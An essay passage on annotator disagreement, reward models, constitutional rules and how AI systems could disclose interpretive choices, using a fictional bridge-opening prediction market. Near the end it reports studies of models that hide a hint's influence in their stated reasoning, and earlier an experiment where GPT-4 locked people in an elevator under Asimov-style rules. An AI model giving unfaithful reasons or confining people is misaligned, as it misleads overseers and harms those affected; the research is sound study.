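*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that Millennial annotators considered the Everest reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A company that recruited mostly people in their thirties could therefore get a different label from one that recruited mostly people in their sixties, even with the same instructions.

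Most datasets reduce the ratings to a *gold label*, the single answer recorded as correct for an item. Developers usually take a majority vote. DICES also has gold labels from safety experts, who accepted replies that changed the subject.

A model trained on the experts' labels would learn that it is allowed to steer away from a false claim, while one trained on the Millennials' labels might learn to correct such a claim. Developers often score a finished model against labels from the same source it was trained on, much as Kota scored models against Kalshi's rulings. Each model would then be marked right under its own group's labels and wrong under the other group's.

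### What majority vote leaves out

The usual form of kappa for two annotators is Cohen's. If p is the share of items that they label the same way and c is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments as abusive or acceptable. Each calls half of them abusive, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the comments, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

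The same 80 agreements can mean much less. If each annotator calls only 10 comments abusive, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ is about −0.11. The annotators then agreed that 80 comments were acceptable but never agreed that a comment was abusive.

Kappa describes a whole set of labels. To describe the disagreement about a single item, researchers often use entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and, for two labels, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the votes are evenly split. If a share pₖ of the annotators chose label k, the entropy is

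H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

When five annotators split 3 to 2, the entropy of their votes is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits. When they vote 5 to 0, the entropy is 0. A majority vote records the same gold label in both cases.

The lost information matters because a 3 to 2 result could easily have gone the other way. Suppose 60% of the annotators a company might hire would call a comment abusive. A random panel of five would still have a majority for "acceptable" about 32% of the time. For a comment that 90% would call abusive, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The gold label for the contested comment depends heavily on which annotators were on the panel, but the finished dataset records both labels the same way.

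### Mistakes and defensible readings

For a long time, researchers mostly treated disagreement as noise. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace this approach to a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every item has one true label, and estimates both the labels and each annotator's error rate. An annotator who often disagrees with the others has less influence on the result.

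In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned whether a single truth exists for every item that crowdworkers label. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued in 2019 that much of the disagreement between annotators about whether one sentence follows from another came from real ambiguity. In 2022, Barbara Plank gave the name *human label variation* to disagreement between annotators that reflects different defensible readings rather than mistakes.

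Having a name for legitimate disagreement doesn't show how common it is. The older view, that disagreement is error, still has good evidence, since annotators get tired and some rush because they are paid by the item. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time. Someone who labels the same comment "abusive" on Monday and "acceptable" on Friday probably doesn't have a different view of what counts as abuse, although the comment might be a borderline case.

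Whether a disagreement counts as a mistake also depends on what the dataset is for. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply one specified view, from descriptive guidelines, under which they give their own. If the DICES instructions had required chatbots to correct false claims, anyone who accepted the Everest reply would have made a mistake, but if annotators had been told to report what they themselves found unsafe, the split between age groups would have been a finding about their views.

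A developer who wants the labels to reflect one view can therefore test the guideline by adding a sentence on how to label a change of subject, then having the same people label the conversations again. If they now agree, the guideline caused the earlier disagreement. But the person who wrote the sentence decided what they would agree on, just as Hart's city council could settle the case of the toy car in advance.

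Another test is whether each annotator reads the guideline in the same particular way repeatedly, since careless errors should be scattered at random. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each answer. Agreement was modest, with a kappa between 0.31 and 0.41 for every pair. Given one label and its explanation, a program identified the annotator about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With an average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time.

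The annotators clearly had lasting habits, but some were habits of writing, such as long explanations or frequent use of "might", so the program may have identified people partly by their prose. A lasting habit can also be a mistake, as when an annotator misunderstands the instructions on the first day and nobody notices.

Oesterling and colleagues built a method that can expose such mistakes. A program turns each conversation into plain features, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". It then finds a short set of rules that predicts one annotator's labels from these features, and compares them with the rules that best predict the experts' labels. To check the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The rules correctly showed which instruction it had followed.

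On the DICES conversations, the method found annotators who had misunderstood the task and answered "unsafe" whenever the user behaved badly, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic, cases the guideline hadn't clearly covered. Labels also differed between social groups. When the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, annotators with a college education called the reply unsafe, while those with a high school education or less called it safe.

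A misunderstanding calls for better training, a gap in the guideline for a clearer guideline, and a conflict of values for a decision about whose values to follow. Oesterling and colleagues admit that gaps and conflicts are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule usually means favoring somebody's values. The program can find the pattern in an annotator's answers, but a person still has to compare that pattern with the guideline to judge whether it is a mistake.

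### Hiring different annotators

If labels only reported what competent readers would agree on, it wouldn't much matter which of them a developer hired. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* with MultiPref, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs.

Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers and the experts each agreed internally. The two groups still gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A smaller comparison on another dataset, between a benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited, gave similar results.

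Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, since pairs on which people agree are probably easier than average. But it is a floor only for how often the groups would differ if neither group were ever split. These roughly 265 reversals are only 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs.

It is also unclear how much of the difference was due to expertise. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs, so two new experts might also have contradicted the original ones fairly often. With only two experts per pair, the data can't show how often. The study is good evidence that labels depend on who assigns them, but weaker evidence that crowdworkers and experts have different standards.

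Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order. When the annotators changed, a chatbot that lost some comparisons gained others, so its overall win rate moved by only about two percentage points. Most of the chatbots were further apart than that. The closest two were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha calculates that with ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range, changing the annotators would have had an 86% chance of altering the ranking, and that with twenty it would almost certainly have done so.

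A stable ranking therefore doesn't prove that the individual labels are stable. Three models that Jha used as judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When a company advertises how often its AI judge "agrees with humans", that rate depends partly on which humans it hired.

Switching to a different model can matter as much. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. They estimate that a new team of human annotators could change between 3,000 and 6,000 labels in the dataset, BeaverTails, because earlier studies had found that people disagree on safety more than models do. The dataset came without detailed guidelines, so each model used its own standard for what was unsafe. The models were also small or old,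 and some of their disagreements were surely plain errors. The disagreement rate combines these errors with the differences in standards, so it doesn't show how much a clear guideline would have helped.

### Replacing annotators with models

Models are much cheaper than people, so many developers now use them as annotators. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way to check whether this is justified for a particular task. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures agreement in both the original and the altered panel. It repeats this with many random samples. The model passes if there is clear statistical evidence that the replacement does not reduce agreement too much.

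By default, the test allows the replacement to increase the annotators' disagreement by up to a tenth. Omar and colleagues measure agreement with a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two annotators. If people score 0.9, their disagreement is 0.1, so agreement may fall by 0.01. If they score only 0.2, it may fall by 0.08. The test is therefore more lenient where people disagree more, which is reasonable up to a point. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

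Researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of the 201 combinations passed, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. Results ranged widely by task, from every model passing on one set of restaurant reviews to none passing on judgments of persuasiveness. For one set of images with independent correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

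That is impressive when there is a correct answer. On questions with several defensible answers, the test favors the most popular one. Omar and colleagues simulated a large group and a small group of annotators with different views and found that a model that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did. In 49 of the 71 real passes, replacing a person with the model raised agreement, and the researchers suggest that in such cases the model may be a better choice than hiring another person. But on a contested question, agreement can also rise because the model replaced someone with a minority view. For projects meant to preserve such views, the researchers propose testing each group separately or failing a model that raises agreement too much.

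A model could avoid this problem by reporting that people are divided. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tested four models on 2,000 Reddit comments and found that they did this poorly. Three to five people had chosen the emotion in each comment from a list of 28, and they all agreed on only about 14% of the comments in the full dataset. Each model labeled every comment 40 times, and the researchers compared the entropy of its answers with that of the human votes.

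The correlation between the models' uncertainty about a comment and people's disagreement about it was between 0.20 and 0.24. Even a perfect model would have fallen well short of 1, because a handful of votes gives only a rough idea of how divided people are. But a much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, so a higher correlation was possible. The four models did best on emotions that people name openly, such as gratitude, and worst on ones a reader has to infer, such as approval and realization. All four were small or inexpensive, and the study didn't include the strongest models available.

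### What a model learns from a split vote

Developers often use annotators' choices to train a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's possible answers. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Suppose three of five annotators prefer the first of two answers. If the developer trains on all five votes, the best fit for this pair is P = 0.6, which requires the scores to differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the target becomes P = 1, and training pushes the scores apart as far as the rest of the data allows. At a difference of 3, the reward model would predict that 95% of people prefer the first answer, although only 60% of the annotators did.

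Keeping each annotator's vote doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting the majority label. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) studies arguments that leave a step unstated. In one tweet, someone refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, and the reader has to supply the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Five annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained such an argument.

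The trained models scored about 0.67 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Models trained on majority labels and models trained on vote shares performed about the same. A model that predicted the whole distribution of votes did equally well on F1 and better predicted how divided the annotators were. A moderator could use that prediction to treat tweets that all five annotators read as claims about infertility differently from tweets that only three read that way.

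Even if a chatbot knows that people split 60 to 40 over whether to correct a believer in a flat Earth, it must still either correct the believer it is talking to or not. Developers who see the vote shares know there is a choice to make, but a single gold label settles that choice without showing that people disagreed.

### Measuring the annotators' discretion

Some developers try to limit this freedom by writing down principles for good answers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much freedom such principles leave. They took pairs of chatbot answers from two safety datasets and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favored. The principles included being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech.

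If at least one principle favors an answer and none opposes it, there is a consensus, and an annotator who applies the principles has nothing to decide. If two principles favor different answers, the annotator has to decide which one should take priority. If no principle favors either answer, the principles give no guidance.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. When they agreed, the human labels still went against them 28.9% of the time in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic and 14.4% of the time in one from Peking University. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary and compare current practice to a kangaroo court.

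That seems too harsh, because the annotators were never given these principles. The researchers borrowed the list from a separate project, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. An annotator who preferred the shorter and clearer of two answers may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. A consensus could also consist of one principle, if the other 20 favored neither answer. GPT-4o also decided which answer each principle favored, which may be why its own choices departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that using a model as the judge is an important limitation.

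Their results on conflicts between principles are more useful. For each pair of principles, they counted which one the annotators sided with when the two favored different responses, and ranked the principles by these counts. No principle took priority every time. Reward models trained on the human labels learned a fairly similar ranking, putting only 14% to 21% of the pairs in the opposite order on Anthropic's dataset. But two chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 44% and 71% of the pairs. A random ranking would reverse about half.

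Buyl and colleagues conclude that training may fail to pass the annotators' priorities on to the chatbot. Before training, the chatbots were already almost as far from the annotators, at 39% and 69%, so training seems to have barely changed their priorities. The researchers measured those priorities by asking each chatbot which of two answers was better, and the answers it writes itself may have changed more. Still, a developer who chose the annotators carefully couldn't assume that the trained chatbot had adopted their readings.

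### Rewriting a rule until the models agree

A developer can also give written principles directly to a model, as Anthropic did in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. The model criticizes and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random from a list, and later judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Those judgments replace human labels in training. The people who write the principles then rely on the model, rather than on annotators, to interpret and apply them as intended.

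*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this going badly. The researchers told GPT-4 to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

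For a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude. Five models judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

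Some of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted Anthropic's rules. Under the original rules, a model chooses which of two answers better supports some value, which it can often do even when the value is vague. The researchers turned these comparisons into absolute requirements, such as whether an answer indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. That is hard to judge for a bread recipe, and most chatbot conversations have just as little to do with humanity's future.

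He and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, using one of 12 methods adapted from legal interpretation, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words or considering the rule's purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, naming a method usually helped, though some rules responded to only a few of the methods. Without such an instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly, though not every rule, so they still follow some method of interpretation when the developer doesn't specify one.

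The other remedy was to have a program reword a rule repeatedly and keep the versions that produced the least disagreement. To measure this, the researchers had one model apply the rule under each of the 12 methods, and calculated the average entropy of its verdicts over 5,000 conversations. These are three of the five results:

| An answer must, originally | Entropy | An answer must, after rewording | Entropy |
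| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty | 0.265 | "not promote or condone torture" and other cruelty | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | 0.345 | "not infringe upon anyone's privacy" or other rights | 0.096 |
| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.016 |

The new wording removes most of the disagreement, but it also removes part of the original rule. A bread recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it is a doubtful case under the original wording and an easy one under the new wording. An answer that calmly lists the arguments for and against torture might satisfy the new rule and break the old one. In their discussion, He and colleagues describe this change the other way round, as if the rule had become stricter. They asked seven people to compare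 the old and new versions, and kept rewordings in which most of them saw no substantial change of meaning. They also accept that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule's author wanted.

For the risk rule, low entropy shows only that the verdicts matched, not that the rule is sensible. The verdict on a bread recipe, for example, could now be a unanimous "no" because a recipe doesn't prioritize humanity's survival.

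Coan and Surden would say that the judgment had moved from the models applying the rule to whoever reworded it. Here, a program reworded the rule to produce agreement. Nobody had to decide whether a chatbot should actively oppose torture or merely avoid promoting it, yet the new wording settles that question for every later conversation.

### Judgment where the instructions run out

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, explains changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI no longer expects interpreting instructions to be enough. It argues that as models grow more capable and take more consequential actions, they have to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. They can then use good judgment where the instructions don't explicitly cover a situation, while staying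 faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version organizes its guidance around five underlying values.

This is close to Hart's view of what a judge does when the rules don't decide a case, and it is a sensible response to rules like the ones about humanity's benefit. A chatbot that understood why people care about torture could tell that bread recipes are harmless without a reworded rule. But being faithful to human intent doesn't settle which reading to prefer when people disagree, as the annotators did over the Everest reply.

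A developer can use examples to show how to handle such cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the old one. He thinks the spec is solid but complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. Buyl and colleagues would call these cases of consensus. If Mowshowitz is right, the people and models who grade answers during training will have to settle the conflicts, and the chatbot will learn from their grades.

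## How an AI system should disclose its interpretive choices

By the time a chatbot answers a question, annotators, graders and developers have made many choices that affect the answer, and the user usually sees none of them. A disclosure can tell the user which choices mattered this time. A full one would contain:

- the sources the system used, and any relevant ones it set aside
- the reading it adopted and the strongest rival reading
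- the method of interpretation
- the evidence threshold and the default rule
- what would change the answer
- who made each of these choices

A developer trains the model, an operator builds a product on it (a prediction market, for example), and a user asks the question. Users can change their own choices by rewording the question, and they can complain to the operator about its instructions. They can do little about the developer's choices except try another model.

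Few people would want all of this with every answer. An invented case helps to show which parts they need.

### A bridge with two opening dates

Suppose a prediction market offers a contract on whether the fictional Alder Bridge opens by 1 June. Pedestrians start using it on 30 May and cars on 3 June. The local press reports on 30 May that the bridge has opened, and later reports the first cars. The city's official page gives the opening date as 2 June, without explaining what happened that day. The contract doesn't define "opens" or name a source.

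Nobody disputes who crossed the bridge or when, but the answer depends on whether "opens" means open to anyone or open to cars, and on which source settles the date.

| Meaning of "opens" | Press reports settle the date | The official page settles the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to anyone | 30 May: Yes | 2 June: No |
| Open to cars | 3 June: No | 2 June: No |

Only one of the four combinations gives Yes. We can't treat that fraction as a 25% probability of Yes, because it changes with how finely we divide the options, even when the facts about the bridge stay the same. If we add "open to buses" as a third meaning, and buses also started on 3 June, only one combination in six gives Yes. If we instead split the press into newspapers and radio, which reported the same dates, two in six give Yes.

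A probability requires weighting the interpretations. Suppose that 80% of competent readers would count the walkers and 70% would follow the press. If these preferences are unrelated, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of readers would answer Yes, even though only one of the four combinations of choices gives that answer. If the preferences are related, the share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The figure would be the share of readers who favor Yes, not the chance that the bridge opened in time, because there is nothing more to find out about the bridge.

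### Five ways to answer

A system could answer the bridge question in at least five forms:

| Form | Answer about the bridge |
| --- | --- |
| Bare verdict | Yes. |
| Verdict with reasons | Yes, because the press reported people crossing on 30 May. |
| Conditional answers | Yes if walkers count and the press settles the date. Otherwise No. |
| Probability or spread | About 56% of readers would answer Yes. |
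| Abstention with referral | The contract doesn't define "opens", so a reviewer will decide. |

A verdict alone is enough when every sensible reading leads to the same answer. Adding reasons lets the user check the facts, but a user could confirm every reason in the table without learning that cars might matter.

Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing a trampoline can be landscaping. ChatGPT gave a verdict with reasons, answering that it can be because it changes the look and function of an outdoor space. Bard gave a conditional answer in a small table, with Yes under a broad definition of landscaping and No under a narrower one about plants. The lawyer Ralph Losey reproduces the judge's opinion in full in Losey (2024), *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*.

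In the body of his opinion, Newsom reported that according to both models the work "just might be" landscaping. That summary omits that Bard answered no. Readers can notice this only because he printed both answers in an appendix, which is a good reason to publish the original output along with a summary. Bard's answer ended by calling the question a matter of opinion with no right or wrong answer, but that doesn't follow from a word having two definitions, because the rest of an insurance policy may show which one applies.

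Conditional answers work best when only a few choices matter. Three separate two-way choices produce eight combinations, and five produce 32. A system can often shorten the list by naming only the conditions that lead to the less common result, as in the table above.

A probability is more useful when the facts are in doubt because, as Jeffrey pointed out, people can then apply their own thresholds. But in the bridge case, a trader would learn less from "56%" than from the conditional answer. A trader who sees only the figure might think nobody knows when the walkers crossed. Vote shares from annotators have the same weakness unless someone explains what the annotators disagreed about.

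Abstaining is honest, but somebody still has to decide who gets paid. A system that refers a question to a reviewer should include its conditional answer, because the reviewer would want it. Abstaining also isn't neutral if the market pays No by default until somebody confirms a Yes.

A market probably needs a verdict together with the conditions on which that verdict depends.

### Asking the question twenty ways

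An operator can also check how stable the answer is. Suppose the Alder market's operator has a standing instruction to prefer press reports to official announcements, so the model only has to decide what "opens" means. The operator words the question 20 ways without changing its content and puts each version to the model in a fresh conversation. The model answers Yes to 14 and No to 6.

This doesn't mean the probability of Yes is 70%, because the operator chose the wordings rather than sampling them at random. Even with a random sample of 20, the share of Yes answers across all similar wordings could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

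The split may mean that the contract leaves the question open, or that the model is unreliable even on clear questions. The operator can find out which by adding a definition to every wording. If the model answers Yes all 20 times when "opens" is defined as open to anyone, and No all 20 times when it is defined as open to cars, the missing definition explains the original split. If the model still divides 14 to 6 with a definition in place, the model is unreliable, and traders need to know that more than they need a list of rival readings.

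Writing the 20 versions takes judgment too. The slightly different wording "Did the bridge open to traffic?" favors the interpretation that "open" means open to cars. The operator should therefore publish the wordings along with the count. Even a unanimous result wouldn't prove that the contract settles the matter.

After these tests, the operator could show traders this disclosure:

> The answer is Yes if "opens" means open to anyone, because walkers began crossing on 30 May, according to press reports. It would be No if "opens" means open to cars (3 June), or if the city's official page settled the date (2 June). The contract specifies neither the meaning nor the source. This market's operator prefers press reports, but no instruction covers the meaning of "opens", so the model followed its own tendency. It answered Yes to 14 of 20 equivalent wordings and No to 6. When either meaning was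 spelled out, its answers were unanimous. You can see the wordings, instructions, sources and model version, or challenge this answer.

The disclosure omits the evidence threshold and the default rule, which belong in the linked record. Everyone agrees on when people and cars crossed, so no reasonable threshold would have changed the result.

The sentence about the model's tendency is the least comfortable to publish, because in it the operator admits that nobody responsible for the market decided what "opens" means. An operator can avoid this by defining the word before trading starts.

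### Judges who publish their prompts

Newsom similarly recommended "full disclosure of both the queries put to the LLMs" and the answers as a best practice for judges. He pointed out that judges rarely explain how they pick one dictionary definition over another. He also suggested trying different prompts on several models and reporting the range of results.

Newsom disclosed more than judges usually do, but his disclosure was still incomplete. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, a close study of Newsom's two opinions, Miller observes that nobody can tell which versions of ChatGPT and Bard Newsom used in the trampoline case. It is also unclear whether his clerk asked both questions in the same chat. ChatGPT's second answer repeats phrases from its first, so it probably built on its own definition of landscaping instead of considering the trampoline question afresh. Newsom also collected very few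 answers, a problem he corrected in his later opinion on physical restraint.

Publishing prompts afterward doesn't reveal the ones a judge tried and discarded, so Miller proposes borrowing preregistration from the health sciences. Before querying a model, the judge would file a plan listing the models, versions, prompts and settings, and would have to explain any departure from it.

Miller concedes that it is unclear who would enforce the plans and that courts may lack the time and money. A dishonest judge could also run the prompts in private and then register only those that gave the answer the judge wanted. Miller thinks this is no worse than choosing a dictionary because its definition suits you, which seems fair. An operator that settles thousands of contracts has an easier task, because it can register one test procedure and apply it to all of them.

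Other judges have followed Newsom in consulting models. Miller cites *Ross v. United States* (2025), in which the District of Columbia's highest court discussed their use. Some rules for lawyers help to catch cases invented by AI. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted. But a lawyer could comply fully with this rule without revealing that a slightly different prompt had produced the opposite reading of a statute.

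The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organization relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include helping courts interpret facts and law, but it is less clear whether a program that settles bets would count. The right to an explanation also does not expressly require anyone to name the strongest rival reading, so "The press reported people crossing on 30 May" could pass as the main element of the decision about the bridge.

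### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Newsom also disclosed that photographs of the trampoline had made him doubt that the work was landscaping, and that he couldn't explain why. Researchers look for the same kind of admission when they test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones.

In a typical test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. According to the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one example, a model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it worked backward from 4 to find an intermediate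 value that led to it. A model settling the bridge contract could likewise follow a headline and then give a definition of "opens" as its reason.

Those two models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the models' written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. They were especially likely to leave out hints that appealed to their tendency to please the user, acknowledging only 53.9% of them.

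A rough keyword count in the same study found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. Final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning, so some of the gap may be ordinary summarizing. The figures also depend on the counting method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Whatever the cause, a disclosure normally appears in the final answer, where the models mentioned the hint less often.

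Hint tests show only what explanations omit, so they can make explanations look worse than they are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a slightly different patient, first without its explanation and then with it. If a is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and b their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is

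(b − a) / (1 − a).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 30% of the errors. The models' explanations removed between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided.

Some explanations were worse than none. For the leading models in the study, about 6% to 9% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A user who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

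Models also have trouble identifying what would change their answers. An earlier study, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), had seven models predict people's incomes, house prices and heart disease, then asked each model to alter the case so that its prediction would flip. On the income questions, 97% of the alterations worked, but many were far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the alterations to the income cases flipped the prediction.

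Newer models may do better, although the more capable models in that study had no clear advantage. A single explanation is weak evidence in any case, because explanations can vary from one run to the next, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

It is safer to change the question and see what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this for thousands of cases in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system finds an odd answer, edits the prompt in several ways and collects 30 new responses to each version. In one case, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had evidently misled it. A full investigation cost only a dollar or two.

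In tests, none of three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's answers.

The two research groups disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict their own behavior and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The studies used different tasks and models, so both results could be right. An operator doesn't have to settle this to write a good disclosure, because it can usually run the test and report what it observed, such as "With 'open to cars' spelled out, the model answered No 20 times out of 20." An explanation such as "The model counted walkers because the contract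 doesn't mention cars" is only a guess, even if the model wrote it.

### What people do with a disclosure

An accurate disclosure can still fail to help its reader. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI that was right half the time. Some saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. Others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word.

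None of the displays made people more accurate. They were right about 66% of the time without any uncertainty information and between 62% and 65% with it. The word-by-word display made them agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. With the step-by-step display, they opened the AI's links on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The researchers suggest that the detailed display may have seemed sufficient on its own.

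The AI's uncertainty scores were unreliable because the researchers deliberately used ordinary methods that are often overconfident. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what a typical product might show, but not of how people would respond to well-calibrated probabilities.

Asking users which reading they mean leaves the choice to the person who cares about it, but it has a similar side effect. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for tasks such as buying a smart lock or finding an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three of the assistant's answers broke one of the user's stated requirements, for example by proposing a two-week delivery when the lock had to be installed within a week.

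People who had answered the assistant's questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 52% of the flawed responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39%. They were more trusting on topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of responses with a mistake there and 43% of responses with a mistake elsewhere.

But they also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61%. The gap in acceptance between correct and flawed answers was similar in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad. A trader who chose "open to cars" from a menu might likewise never check whether the system had the right date for the cars.

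Listing sources has mixed effects as well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes some experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers and others in which citations raised trust despite weak support. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. A link to the city's official page would therefore help only the traders who opened it. Others might take the link as confirmation of a Yes that the page contradicts.

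None of these experiments tested a disclosure like the one for the bridge, which identifies the exact reading that would reverse the answer. That might work better than a score, because it gives the reader something definite to check. A fair trial would measure whether people make better decisions, since participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied but also accepted more mistakes.

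### When to leave a choice out

Deciding which alternatives to list is also an interpretive choice. The Alder disclosure names cars but not buses, and somebody had to decide that. Coan and Surden recommend asking a model for competing perspectives and for the assumptions behind its answer, but the model still selects which perspectives to give.

The objection is correct, but a bad list of readings does less harm than a hidden choice. A trader who sees "open to anyone" and "open to cars" can easily think of buses, but may not realize that the word "open" was in question if the answer is only "Yes". People with something at stake are also good at finding rival readings. The operator could invite both sides to propose readings before the model answers, and list any that would change the result.

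Many people won't read long caveats. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants opened the sources for fewer than half of the responses, even though they knew that careful answers would earn a bonus. The first two sentences of an answer should therefore include the condition that could reverse it, and the other caveats can go behind a link. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes is nearly useless here because it is equally true of every answer.

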